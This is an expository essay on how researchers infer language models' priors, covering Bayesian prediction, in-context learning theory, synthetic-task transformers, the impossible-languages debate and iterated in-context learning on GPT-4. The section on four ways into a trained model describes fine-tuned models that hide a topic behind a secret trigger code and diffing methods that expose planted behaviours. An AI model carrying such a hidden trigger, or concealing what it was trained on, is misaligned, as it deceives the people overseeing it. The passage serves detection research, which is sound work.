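# Inspecting the Priors of Language Models to Learn What Training Taught Them

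## What a prior is and how a model's priors could be inspected

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. Developers train it on text to set its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. From this training the model learns grammar and facts, but also expectations, such as how long people tend to live, which of two answers is likelier, and what a customer who keeps choosing early flights probably cares about. A prior expresses such expectations as the probabilities a reasoner gives to the possible answers before seeing the evidence at hand.

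An outsider who knows only part of a model's training data may want to find out which expectations the model learned in training. Reading the data would help, but *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that the data for fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model to a new job) are often unpublished or too large to work through. Good testing doesn't settle the question either. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) notes that it often remains unclear which behaviours fine-tuning has produced, since some appear only in rare contexts that no tester thought to try.

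Researchers sometimes train a model, called the student, to imitate the outputs of another model or a program, called the teacher. This is known as distillation. The teacher may be a larger language model or a short program that computes ideal answers. When it is such a program, researchers know exactly what the student should have learned.

### Bayes' rule and a man's lifespan

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, show how a prior combines with evidence using the example of meeting a 50-year-old man and predicting his total lifespan. The prior comes from actuarial tables. Leaving infant mortality aside, lifespans roughly follow a bell curve with a mean of 75 years and a standard deviation of 16. The evidence is the man's present age, and its likelihood is the probability of meeting him at that age given a particular total lifespan. Griffiths and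 Tenenbaum assume that you are equally likely to meet a man at any point in his life, so the likelihood is 1 divided by the total lifespan, and zero for any lifespan shorter than his present age.

Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, states the rule for any finite list of hypotheses. Applied to the man, with the upright bar read as "given", it becomes

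$$P(\text{lifespan} \mid \text{age}) = \frac{P(\text{age} \mid \text{lifespan}) \times P(\text{lifespan})}{P(\text{age})}$$

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence. The denominator rescales the result and is the sum of the numerator over every candidate lifespan. If the only candidate lifespans are 60 and 80, the bell curve gives them prior weights of about 40% and 60%. Meeting the man at 50 is slightly more probable if he lives to 60 (1/60 against 1/80), so the posterior moves to about 47% and 53%. If he had been 70, the posterior probability of the shorter lifespan would have been zero.

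Griffiths and Tenenbaum compute a posterior over all possible lifespans and take its median as the best guess. For a man of 18, 39 or 51, the guess is about 75. For a man of 75 it is several years above his current age, and for a man of 96 it is only slightly above. Other quantities need different priors. Film takings follow a power law, with many small earners and a few huge ones, so the best guess for a film's total is a fixed multiple of its takings so far. A film that has made $40 million should end near $60 million. Applying the same multiple to lifespans would predict that a 10-year-old girl will die at 15 and her 75-year-old grandfather at 112.

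We can therefore infer someone's prior from the pattern of their predictions. When Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked undergraduates how long a pharaoh would reign, the guesses were too high. They then asked 35 other undergraduates for the length of a typical reign. The median answer, 30 years, corresponded to a prior with the right shape but nearly twice the true scale, and predictions based on that mistaken prior closely matched the guesses. For time spent on hold to a box office, where the true distribution was in dispute, they looked for the prior that best fitted people's predictions. This is an *inferred prior*, meaning the prior that best explains a set of answers if we treat whoever gave them as following Bayes' rule.

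A prior also depends on how someone chooses to list the possibilities. Wu uses Hume's example of a die with one mark on four faces and another mark on the other two. If every face is equally likely, the first mark is twice as likely as the second. Calling a model's prior "flat" or "skewed" therefore requires deciding what counts as one possibility.

### Token probabilities and three meanings of "prior"

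Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network uses the text so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. A program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

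Training adjusts a model's weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* that the average training penalty equals the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and the true ones, plus a constant. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal. A perfect learner would therefore reproduce the statistics of its training text. After "Albert Einstein was", it would give "German", "a physicist" and "wise" the same probabilities as they have in that text.

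Real learners fit the data imperfectly, in ways that depend on both the learner and the text. Here the word "prior" becomes confusing, because researchers use it for different things.

In one sense, a model's prior is its inductive bias, meaning what it tends to learn from given data because of its architecture, starting weights and training method. Two networks trained on identical text can therefore behave differently. Questioning a single trained model cannot isolate this bias, because its answers also depend on the training data. To isolate it, researchers have to train models under controlled conditions and vary one factor at a time.

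More often the word refers to the expectations stored in the weights after training. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tried to elicit these expectations by asking OpenAI's GPT-4 the lifespan question. The weights stay fixed from one prompt to the next, so background knowledge that shapes the answer but isn't in the prompt must come from them. Researchers can inspect these expectations by questioning the model or by inferring them from its answers. Comparing the model with an earlier version shows how training changed them.

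A prior can also be the belief a model holds at one point in a conversation. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistant that recommends flights over five rounds and sees the user's choice after each. The assistant's posterior after round three is its prior for round four. Because this belief changes without any change to the weights, a researcher has to measure it during the conversation, through the model's token probabilities or its activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes a particular text.

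What counts as a prior depends on when one starts counting evidence. Wu notes that when learners form general expectations from several categories and apply them to a new one, their prior for the new task can reflect earlier evidence. Likewise, a language model's prior in a conversation is the result of its training.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 put its highest probability on "Polish", though the prompt contained no instruction to give nationalities.

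Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed the account that most work on model priors leans on. Documents hang together. A short biography tends to go from name to nationality to occupation, and a model that predicts its next word well has to work out what sort of document it is dealing with. Xie and colleagues call the hidden variable behind a document its concept. A prompt full of names and nationalities then poses a familiar problem, and the prediction averages over the possible concepts:

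$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

The second factor is a posterior, which by Bayes' rule combines how common the concept was in training with how well it explains the examples. The evidence for a wrong concept relative to the right one scales as exp(*n·r*), where *n* is the number of examples and *r* is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If *r* converges to a negative value, the wrong concept's share of the posterior shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate, and the right concept eventually determines the prediction.

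The inference is harder because prompts look odd compared with ordinary text. Biographies, for example, rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the inference still succeeds if each example gives more information about the concept than the odd format adds in error, and if the right concept was among those behind the training text. Their proof also assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly and that the documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple chain-like text generators. In their supporting experiments on a small artificial dataset, both transformers (the architecture of current language models) and an older kind of network learned in context. Larger models learned in context better than smaller ones even when their training loss was the same, which the theory doesn't explain.

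Jiao and colleagues object to the assumption of an exact fit and derive an error bound instead. Their bound is hardly more realistic, because it requires a network whose width grows like the vocabulary size raised to a power just above the maximum text length, which nobody could build. Their other objection, which seems more useful, is to some earlier theory implying that examples always make the task clearer. The evidence contradicts this, and they attribute the mistake to ignoring lopsided priors. If training made one task far more common than another, a few examples of the rarer task may not be enough to overcome the prior.

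Evidence from full-sized models comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers in keeping with some persona, such as one that finds life meaningless, and measured how readily the model went along. In their account the log odds of the persona are a sum:

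$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

Here *c* is the persona, *c′* its absence and *x* the prompt. Examples add to the last term. Adding a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations that pushes behaviour towards a trait, works like a change to the prior term. The fitted formula predicted held-out behaviour with a correlation of 0.98. However, it counts each further example for less than the one before, whereas strict Bayesian updating that treated the examples as independent would gain about the same evidence from each on average. The Bayesian reading therefore looks like a good approximation once this discount is included. Direct tests of whether models update by Bayes' rule are a separate subject.

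If this reading is right, the prompt supplies evidence and the weights supply the prior, so a researcher who controls the prompt can hope to recover the prior. Zhu and Griffiths state that their method relies on this reading.

### Four routes into a trained model

The simplest way to inspect a model's priors is to ask the model about them. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes a method that uses a language model as the expert who supplies priors for a separate statistical model. It also raises the concern that the language model may not use the same priors for its own predictions. Asking can fail badly. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned models to dwell on a hidden topic, such as American basketball, only when a message opened with a secret code. They then asked each model, without giving the code, what topic it had been trained on, and had a second model guess the topic from the reply. The guesses scored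 an average of 1.21 on a five-point scale. Asking twenty casual questions raised the average only to 1.38.

A second approach infers the prior from how the model answers other questions, as with the pharaohs, rather than from what it reports about itself. Zhu and Griffiths do this with chains of predictions, in which each prediction supplies the evidence for the next prompt. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions* (Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, 2026) uses the token probabilities of a fixed set of answers. Neither method needs access to the weights, but both need an assumption about how the model treats the evidence in the prompt.

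Researchers can read activations only if they have access to the model's internals. They usually use a linear probe, a simple linear model trained to predict some quantity from the activations. Tsvilodub and colleagues train probes to recover the student's belief about a traveller's preferences, using the beliefs of an ideal Bayesian program as the correct answers. Because probes need such answers for training, they can find only what researchers thought to look for. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information it finds. To test that, researchers use activation patching, in which they replace or blend internal activations and check whether the output changes.

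The remaining approach, model diffing, compares a model with an earlier version of itself. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) builds on existing methods of this kind. One subtracts the old weights from the new, layer by layer, and extracts the directions in which they differ most. Another runs both models on the opening tokens of unrelated text and averages the difference in activations. Kocher and colleagues need only the logits. They run both models on ordinary web text and count which tokens fine-tuning boosts most often. For example, a model fine-tuned on documents about cakes may favour "cake" in passages unrelated to baking. The difference in a token's logits equals the logarithm of the ratio between its new and old probabilities, plus a constant that is the same for every token in that context, so it can be read directly as a change in the model's priors.

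Diffing can also reveal things that nobody meant to teach. One of Kocher and colleagues' test models had learned false facts about baking and about comments in Python code. Their method found clusters of tokens for those two subjects, as well as a cluster almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic training documents.

Other researchers use methods that describe the differences in words. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions of the activation difference identified the secret word planted by fine-tuning in most of the models tested. Goel and colleagues trained a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own weight changes. On hidden topics, the model scored 4.76 with the add-on, compared with 1.21 when it was simply asked. But an add-on trained for hidden topics was nearly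 useless for summarising news stories that a model had learned, and vice versa. All of these comparisons require the earlier model and recover only the change in expectations, so recovering the whole prior also requires knowing what the earlier model expected.

### What an inferred prior describes

Of the four methods, inference from answers produces the tidiest results, often a neat curve over lifespans or stereotypes. Such a curve is easy to mistake for something found inside the model, and Cheng and colleagues warn against this. They treat a model *as if* it first drew a hidden state from a prior and then answered accordingly, but they do not assume that it works this way internally. They call the recovered distribution a summary of the model's preferences, not an object it stores.

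Such caution is warranted because a rule of thumb such as "say 75 for the young and middle-aged, and add a few years for the old" would give much the same lifespan predictions as the Bayesian calculation without using a distribution. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition: The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?*, raised a similar objection to the original human experiment. Each participant had made only one prediction about each kind of event, so the Bayesian model was fitting averages over many people. They conjectured that the averaging accounted for most of the fit, and constructed simple heuristics as a rival explanation. If so, the averaged predictions could reflect a prior that no individual participant had. The same may be true when a researcher pools many sampled answers from one model.

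Even when a reasoner follows Bayes' rule, an inspector can recover only the product of its prior and likelihood from its answers. Suppose a model uses a man's age only to rule out shorter lifespans, and ignores the chance of meeting him at that age. An inspector who assumes the 1/lifespan likelihood will infer a prior tilted too far towards long lives. If the prior's true mean is 75 and its standard deviation is 16, this assumption would raise the inferred mean to about 78.4.

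An inferred prior can still be useful if it predicts answers to questions that weren't used to fit it, but a claim about the model's internals requires evidence from those internals. Tsvilodub and colleagues distinguish between the option a model picks, the probabilities it assigns to the options, and the belief about the user that should underlie both. Quite different beliefs can produce the same probabilities, and different probabilities can produce the same pick. A student model that recommends the same flights as an ideal Bayesian program may therefore have reached those recommendations by a different process.

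## Transformers trained on tasks drawn from a known distribution

Nobody knows exactly what prior GPT-4 should have learned from its training text, so researchers can't check a prior inferred from its answers against the correct one. To avoid this problem, they invent a family of tasks, sample some of them, generate sequences from those samples, and train a small transformer from scratch to predict each next token. Because they chose the tasks, they can write down the prior that the model should have learned.

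There are two reasonable candidates for that prior. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, call them the memorizing predictor, *M*, and the generalizing predictor, *G*. *M* spreads its prior evenly over the tasks used in training and gives everything else zero. The prior of *G* is the full distribution from which the researchers sampled those tasks. Both then follow Bayes' rule:

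$$M(\text{next} \mid \text{seen}) = \sum_{w \,\in\, \text{training tasks}} p(w \mid \text{seen})\, f_w(\text{next})$$

$$G(\text{next} \mid \text{seen}) = \int p(w \mid \text{seen})\, f_w(\text{next})\, dw$$

Here *w* is a task, *f_w*(next) is the probability of the next token under that task, and *p*(*w* | seen) is the posterior probability of the task given the tokens so far.

### Two priors over coins

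Suppose each task is a coin with its own probability of heads. One model trains only on coins whose probability is 0.2 or 0.8, in equal numbers. Another trains on coins whose probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both then see ten heads in a row.

Ten heads are 4¹⁰ times as probable under the 0.8 coin as under the 0.2 coin, or about a million to one, so the first model should predict heads with probability 0.80. No run of heads should push its prediction above that. With a uniform prior, the correct prediction after *h* heads in *n* tosses is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 11/12, or about 0.92, after ten heads in ten tosses.

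| Tosses seen | Biases 0.2 and 0.8 only | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 head | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 3 heads | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 10 heads | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 5 heads, 5 tails | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Short runs barely distinguish the two priors. After five heads and five tails, the two models make the same prediction from very different posteriors. The first should give its two coins equal probability, while the second should favour a roughly fair coin. One more head would reveal the difference, moving the first model's prediction to 0.68 and the second's only to 0.54. An inspector therefore has to choose evidence for which the candidate priors lead to different predictions.

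*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that a model's in-context performance on one task depends on the whole collection of tasks it was trained on. For example, if the only training task is predicting tosses of one biased coin, earlier tosses carry no information about later ones, so there is nothing to learn in context.

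### Which of the two priors a transformer learns

On the training tasks no predictor can beat *M*, so you might expect a well-trained transformer to end up close to it. Often it doesn't. Wurgaft and colleagues studied when this happens, using three kinds of task:

- **Balls and urns.** Each urn holds several types of ball in its own proportions, and the model sees a series of draws from one urn. *M* works out which of the training urns this is likely to be. *G* ignores the training urns and estimates the proportions from the draws so far, adding a small constant to each count.
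- **Linear regression.** Each task is a hidden set of weights that turns inputs into noisy outputs. *M* averages over the sets of weights used in training, while *G* amounts to ridge regression, a standard method that fits the examples while keeping the weights small.
- **Classification.** The model sees noisy copies of items with their labels, then one item whose label is missing. *M* relies on item-label pairs learned in training, and *G* relies on the pairs in the sequence.

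They varied task diversity (the number of tasks in the training set) and the length of training. For each combination, they measured whether the transformer's predictions were closer to *M* or to *G*. The same pattern appeared in all three settings. Transformers trained on few tasks behaved like *M*, and those trained on many behaved like *G*. At intermediate diversity, they first behaved like *G* and then, with further training, like *M*. In this shift, which researchers call transient generalization, a model can lose its ability to handle new urns while it gets better at the old ones.

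Their explanation treats training itself as Bayesian inference over the two predictors. The log odds of *M* against *G* after *N* training steps are

$$\log \frac{p(M \mid \text{training})}{p(G \mid \text{training})} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L \;-\; \log 2\,\left(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\right)$$

Δ*L* is how much lower *M*'s average loss on the training data is than *G*'s. *K* is the complexity of each predictor, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimated by compressing its code and data and taking the size of the smallest resulting file. *M* has to store every training task, so its complexity grows with diversity, while *G* needs only a general rule. Early in training the complexity term dominates and favours *G*. The loss term grows with *N* and eventually favours *M*. It grows more slowly than *N* because networks use their data imperfectly. Bigelow and colleagues needed a similar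 discount on later examples when they modelled learning from prompts.

The average of the two predictors' outputs, weighted by these odds, should match the transformer's output. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only three numbers (α, β and γ) to checkpoints from 11 training runs, then tested the formula on conditions left out of the fit. Across 72 combinations of setting and network size, it explained an average of 97% of the variance in the regression predictions, agreed with 92% of the classifications, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the urn predictions. It also correctly predicted that the switch from *G* to *M* would come disproportionately later as diversity increased, although the last two switches they observed deviated from the predicted curve.

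Raventós and colleagues, who popularized the diversity threshold, had earlier called the generalizing behaviour non-Bayesian because *M* is the optimal predictor for the training distribution. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that it is Bayesian for a learner with a prior preference for simple solutions. Their reply seems worth taking seriously because the prior has a fixed form and predicts new cases. Without those constraints, the reply would explain little, since some prior can rationalize almost any behaviour.

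This account is incomplete. It covers only sequences from the training tasks, uses compressed file size as a rough proxy for how hard a predictor is for a transformer to implement, and doesn't explain how the network mixes the predictors. Two predictors may also be too few, since *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares four Bayesian predictors. Independent theoretical work does support the order of events. In a solvable model of documents built from topics, *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives a diversity threshold above which the general solution appears first and is later replaced by the specialized one. The general solution lasts longer when there are more topics.

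### Reading the prior from generated sequences

These comparisons all assume that researchers already have the right candidates. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) recover the prior without naming candidates first in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* They give a coin model an empty prompt, let it generate a long series of tosses, and record the share of heads. That share is one sample from the model's implicit prior over biases, and repeating this many times builds up the whole distribution. Starting from a prompt that already contains tosses gives the posterior.

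They tried this on a transformer trained with a uniform prior over biases. The recovered prior was close to uniform, and after a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros, the recovered posterior closely followed the exact one, which has a mean of about 0.18. They then applied the method to urns, regression and Markov chains (sequences in which each token depends on the one before). With only four or eight training tasks, the recovered priors matched those tasks rather than the wider distribution they were drawn from. The diversity threshold and transient generalization appeared again. For urns, the recovered posteriors showed the shift from memorizing to generalizing at a prompt length where comparing predictions did not.

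The method relies on a theorem of de Finetti. If the probability of a sequence doesn't depend on the order of its tokens, the sequence behaves as though someone had first drawn a coin's bias from a prior and then tossed the coin repeatedly. A trained transformer satisfies this condition only approximately, and nobody has found a practical way to check whether the approximation is good enough. In one regression test, on a prompt unlike the training data, the recovered posterior matched neither *M* nor *G*. Aswadi and colleagues could not tell whether the model had departed from both or the method had failed. They also don't know whether the method would work on full-sized language models.

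### A prior over invented languages

The tasks described so far are tiny. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) applied the same method to data closer to real text. Their Prior-Fitted Language Model has about 300 million parameters and was trained on 150 billion bytes, none of them from a human language.

Each training sequence came from a new synthetic "language", a small random machine with 8 to 32 nodes, each holding a number between −1 and 1. At each step the nodes update from the values of other nodes, using randomly chosen equations and a little noise, though some nodes change only every 2, 4, 8 or more steps, which creates links between distant parts of the sequence. The machine then outputs one byte, determined by whether each of eight nodes is high or low. Because no language recurs, the model can't memorize one and can only reduce its loss by working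 out from the bytes so far what sort of machine is producing them.

English is not the output of such a machine, but the noise gives every possible byte sequence some probability, so a posterior exists even for English. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich froze the weights and gave the model Wikipedia text in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. A model that guesses evenly among all 256 byte values needs eight bits to encode each byte. After a million bytes of context, this one needed between 0.9 and 2.4, depending on the language. (The languages aren't directly comparable, because a Chinese character takes about three bytes and an English letter one.)

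The model picked up other kinds of structure too. After 8,192 examples, it correctly identified the larger of two three-digit numbers 97% of the time when one was half the other, but only 68% of the time when they differed by a fifteenth. It compressed source code to 1.54 bits per byte, against 1.82 for PPMd, a general-purpose compression program. On a sequence marking which whole numbers are prime, it needed 0.28 bits per symbol, compared with 0.37 for a predictor that knows only how primes become rarer as numbers grow. On the binary digits of π, it never did better than chance. A short program can generate those digits, but they contain no pattern that the model could use to infer the program.

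A prior with no words or grammar in it can still support a good deal of learning about real text, though the model predicts Wikipedia less well than ordinary language models trained on trillions of tokens. The model never trained on real text, but Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose the settings of their random machines by how well the resulting models transferred to natural language, so some information about real languages entered the prior through their choices.

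Other researchers use synthetic data as a warm-up before ordinary training. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reports that a warm-up on cellular automata, simple systems that evolve step by step under local rules, lowered a 400-million-parameter model's perplexity on web text from 17.83 to 16.32. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options that would leave a model as uncertain as it is about the next token, so lower is better. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) finds that several passes over 100 million tokens of real text beat every synthetic curriculum it tried. It also finds that the benefits of synthetic warm-ups shrink as the amount of natural text grows, as they should if the warm-up acts as a prior, which matters most when evidence is scarce. It is less clear what the warm-up teaches the model, but *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale,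 but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) rejects the idea that it instils a prior about grammar.

### What the learner adds: the dispute over impossible languages

Inductive bias also affects what the models learn in these experiments. When Wurgaft and colleagues widened the inner layers of their transformers and kept the tasks the same, the models memorized more, which corresponds to a lower complexity penalty in their formula.

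Such inductive biases are hotly debated in the study of human language. Many linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky hold that children are born with biases that make some conceivable languages, such as one whose grammar depends on counting words, unlearnable or at least unnatural. In 2023 Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull wrote that programs like ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". Kallini and colleagues tested the claim in 2024 by training GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on English and on English altered by artificial rules. Some rules shuffled or reversed the words, and others moved a grammatical marker a fixed distance from its verb. The model learned real English more efficiently, which suggested that it shares at least some human biases.

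In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) repeated the exercise with nine languages and six alterations. The natural version was easier in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give (p = 0.892). Differences between languages were also much larger than differences between natural and altered versions. For example, Russian and Italian were harder for GPT-2 than every altered version of the other seven languages.

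The count of 28 is less decisive than it looks, because it ignores the size of each difference. Many pairs of learning curves almost coincided, and one of the alterations only swapped the first and third words of each sentence. Swapping neighbouring words throughout, which disrupts local patterns more, made the language harder to learn in eight of nine cases. Ziv and colleagues also used a different tokenizer and training schedule from Kallini and colleagues. They acknowledge that these choices could have changed the results, but argue that a sound measure of learnability shouldn't be so sensitive to them.

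Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, object to the interpretation of the original experiment. In their reading, only two of its altered languages were much harder than English. One shuffled words at random, so it had no word order to learn. The other used a different fixed shuffle for each sentence length, which amounts to learning many languages at once. They argue that any learner would struggle with these two, so the difficulty is not evidence of a human-like bias, and that success on the remaining impossible languages is evidence against one. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) adds that the original ranking of languages by impossibility was arbitrary because it was not based on an explicit measure of how many linguistic rules each language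 broke.

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that Bowers and Mitchell misdescribe the experiment, which Futrell co-authored and in which every altered version was harder than English. They think language models have soft biases, which make some structures easier to learn without ruling others out, and which may be useful well beyond language. They don't claim that the models share all human biases or can learn only human languages. They also doubt that people meet the standard Bowers and Mitchell set. In a 2003 experiment by Musso and colleagues, volunteers learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language.

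Both descriptions of the evidence can be right, because the gaps vary so much in size. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 on similar alterations of English. Its perplexity was higher than on ordinary English by 1% for fully reversed sentences, 10% for partly reversed ones, 58% for shuffles fixed by sentence length and 84% for random shuffles. The gaps were smaller in larger models. In Qwen2.5-14B, which has 14 billion parameters, the gap was 17% for the fixed shuffles and 3% for partly reversed sentences. But the larger models had already trained on huge amounts of natural text before they were fine-tuned on the altered versions, so their results show how well a pretrained model adapts rather than what biases an untrained one has.

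Artificial languages allow a cleaner test than English. In *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026) built languages of six symbols in which the nearest few symbols give no information about the next one, so a model has to look further back. For comparison, they rearranged the same material so that nearby symbols helped. GPT-2, trained from scratch, came within 1% of the best possible loss on every language, but it took noticeably longer on the ones that required looking back, and the delay generally grew with the distance. Testing only the finished models would have missed this bias toward nearby symbols.

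This fits Futrell and Mahowald's picture of a soft bias that enough data can overcome, and it makes the word "biasless" in Ziv and colleagues' title look too strong. It doesn't show that the bias separates possible from impossible human languages, and Ziv and colleagues' results suggest that the bias separates them poorly. The bias may come from the training task rather than the transformer design. In McInnerney and colleagues' tests, DeBERTa, a transformer that learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, learned the two kinds of language equally easily, though it also differs from GPT-2 in other ways. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (Kallini and Potts, 2025) proposes changing such features, for instance by limiting a model's memory for distant words, to find out which changes make its biases more like people's.

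## GPT-4's priors elicited by chains of predictions

Researchers outside OpenAI can't see GPT-4's weights, and they can't retrain it on tasks they choose, as they can with a small transformer. They can only send it prompts and read the replies. Psychologists work under much the same restriction with people. In 2024 Zhu and Griffiths applied iterated learning, a method from psychology, to GPT-4 and called it iterated in-context learning. Each answer from the model determines the evidence in the next prompt. After enough rounds, the answers should be distributed according to the model's prior.

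### A method developed for people

Iterated learning began as a model of how languages change. Children learn a language from adults who learned it the same way, so any slight preference that learners share affects the language again in each generation. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) analyzed the case where every learner follows Bayes' rule. Each learner hears some utterances, computes a posterior over the possible languages, samples one from it, and produces utterances for the next learner. After many generations, the chance that a learner speaks a given language equals that language's prior probability, whatever the first learner heard, because the prior acts at every step while the influence of the first utterances fades.

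Psychologists could therefore build such a chain in the laboratory and infer the learners' prior from its later steps. In *Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning*, Griffiths, Christian and Kalish (2006) ran each chain within a single participant, much as one might question a single model repeatedly. Participants saw two members of a "species" of amoeba and chose which four of eight possible amoebae made up the species. A computer then drew two members of the chosen species to show the same participant in a later trial. Within a few rounds, most choices were species defined by one feature, such as a round nucleus. People in earlier experiments had learned this kind of category most easily.

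The lifespan chain comes from *The Wisdom of Individuals* (Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish, 2009), in which 35 people made 20 linked predictions about each of eight quantities. The study was partly a response to Mozer and colleagues, who had objected that individuals may remember only a couple of examples and look Bayesian only on average. A chain can distinguish these accounts. Suppose someone remembers two men who died at 70 and 89, and answers with the lowest remembered lifespan above the age in the question. Once that person answers 70, every later age will be 70 or less and will prompt the same answer, so the chain gets stuck. For four of the six quantities analysed, the Bayesian account fitted people's pooled answers better than the two-memory rule, which did slightly better for lifespans and the length of poems.

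Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, had already tried a similar idea on BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words instead of continuing a text. They took a sentence, hid one token at random, let BERT replace it, and repeated this many thousands of times, so that the sentences became samples from BERT's prior over sentences. They knew what text BERT had trained on, so they could compare the samples with it. The frequency ranks of words in 5,000 sampled sentences correlated at 0.75 with those in the training text. The samples had slightly too many nouns and too few verbs, and some were sentences hardly anyone would write, such as "She grew up with three sisters and ten sisters."

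### The lifespan chain, step by step

The procedure for GPT-4 is short:

1. Ask what age a random man of a given age might reach, and request a single number.
2. Draw a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, with every age equally likely.
3. Ask the same question about the new age, and repeat.

In the published version of their paper, Zhu and Griffiths illustrate this with a 20-year-old man. The model predicts that he will live to 65. An ordinary program then draws a new age between 1 and 65, following the assumption in the original lifespan task that you are equally likely to meet a man at any point in his life. It draws 51, and the model predicts 78. The next draw is 32, and the model predicts 89.

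Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each quantity and treated the final answers as samples from the prior. They used an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo with a knowledge cutoff of December 2023. Temperature controls how strongly token selection favours the most likely tokens, and they set it to 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

### Why the answers should converge to the prior

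Call an answer *h* and the evidence *d*. Suppose that the answers across many chains already follow the prior *p*(*h*). The program draws evidence from *p*(*d* | *h*), so each piece of evidence turns up with its overall probability *p*(*d*). A Bayesian model then draws its next answer, *h′*, from the posterior. The probability of getting *h′* is

$$\sum_d p(d)\,\frac{p(d \mid h')\,p(h')}{p(d)} = p(h')\sum_d p(d \mid h') = p(h')$$

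The *p*(*d*) terms cancel, and the last sum equals one because it covers all the possible evidence. So if the answers at one step are distributed according to the prior, the answers at the next step will be too.

The chains also reach the prior from other starting points. Griffiths and Kalish showed that each chain is a Gibbs sampler, a standard algorithm that samples two quantities jointly by drawing each in turn, given the current value of the other. Here the program draws the evidence given the answer, and the model draws the answer given the evidence. Known theorems guarantee that the chain converges from any start if it can get from any answer to any other and doesn't move in a fixed cycle. In practice, a chain can get stuck for a long time. BERT's chains tended to stay on phrases like "Papua New Guinea", in which no single word is likely to change while the others stay the same, so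 Yamakoshi and colleagues occasionally restarted them from blanks.

A case with two hypotheses is small enough to check by hand. Let hypothesis A have a prior of 0.8 and B a prior of 0.2. A positive observation has a probability of 0.5 under A and 0.9 under B. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of A is 0.40/0.58, or 0.690, after a positive observation and 0.40/0.42, or 0.952, after a negative one. The chance that the next answer is A therefore depends on the current answer:

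- From A, it is 0.5 × 0.690 + 0.5 × 0.952 = 0.821.
- From B, it is 0.9 × 0.690 + 0.1 × 0.952 = 0.716.

In the long run, moves from A to B must balance moves from B to A. The chance of leaving A is 1 − 0.821 = 0.179, so

$$\text{long-run share of A} = \frac{0.716}{0.716 + 0.179} = 0.80$$

which is the prior. Convergence is fast here. A chain that starts at B has a 0.716 chance of being at A after one step, 0.791 after two and 0.799 after three.

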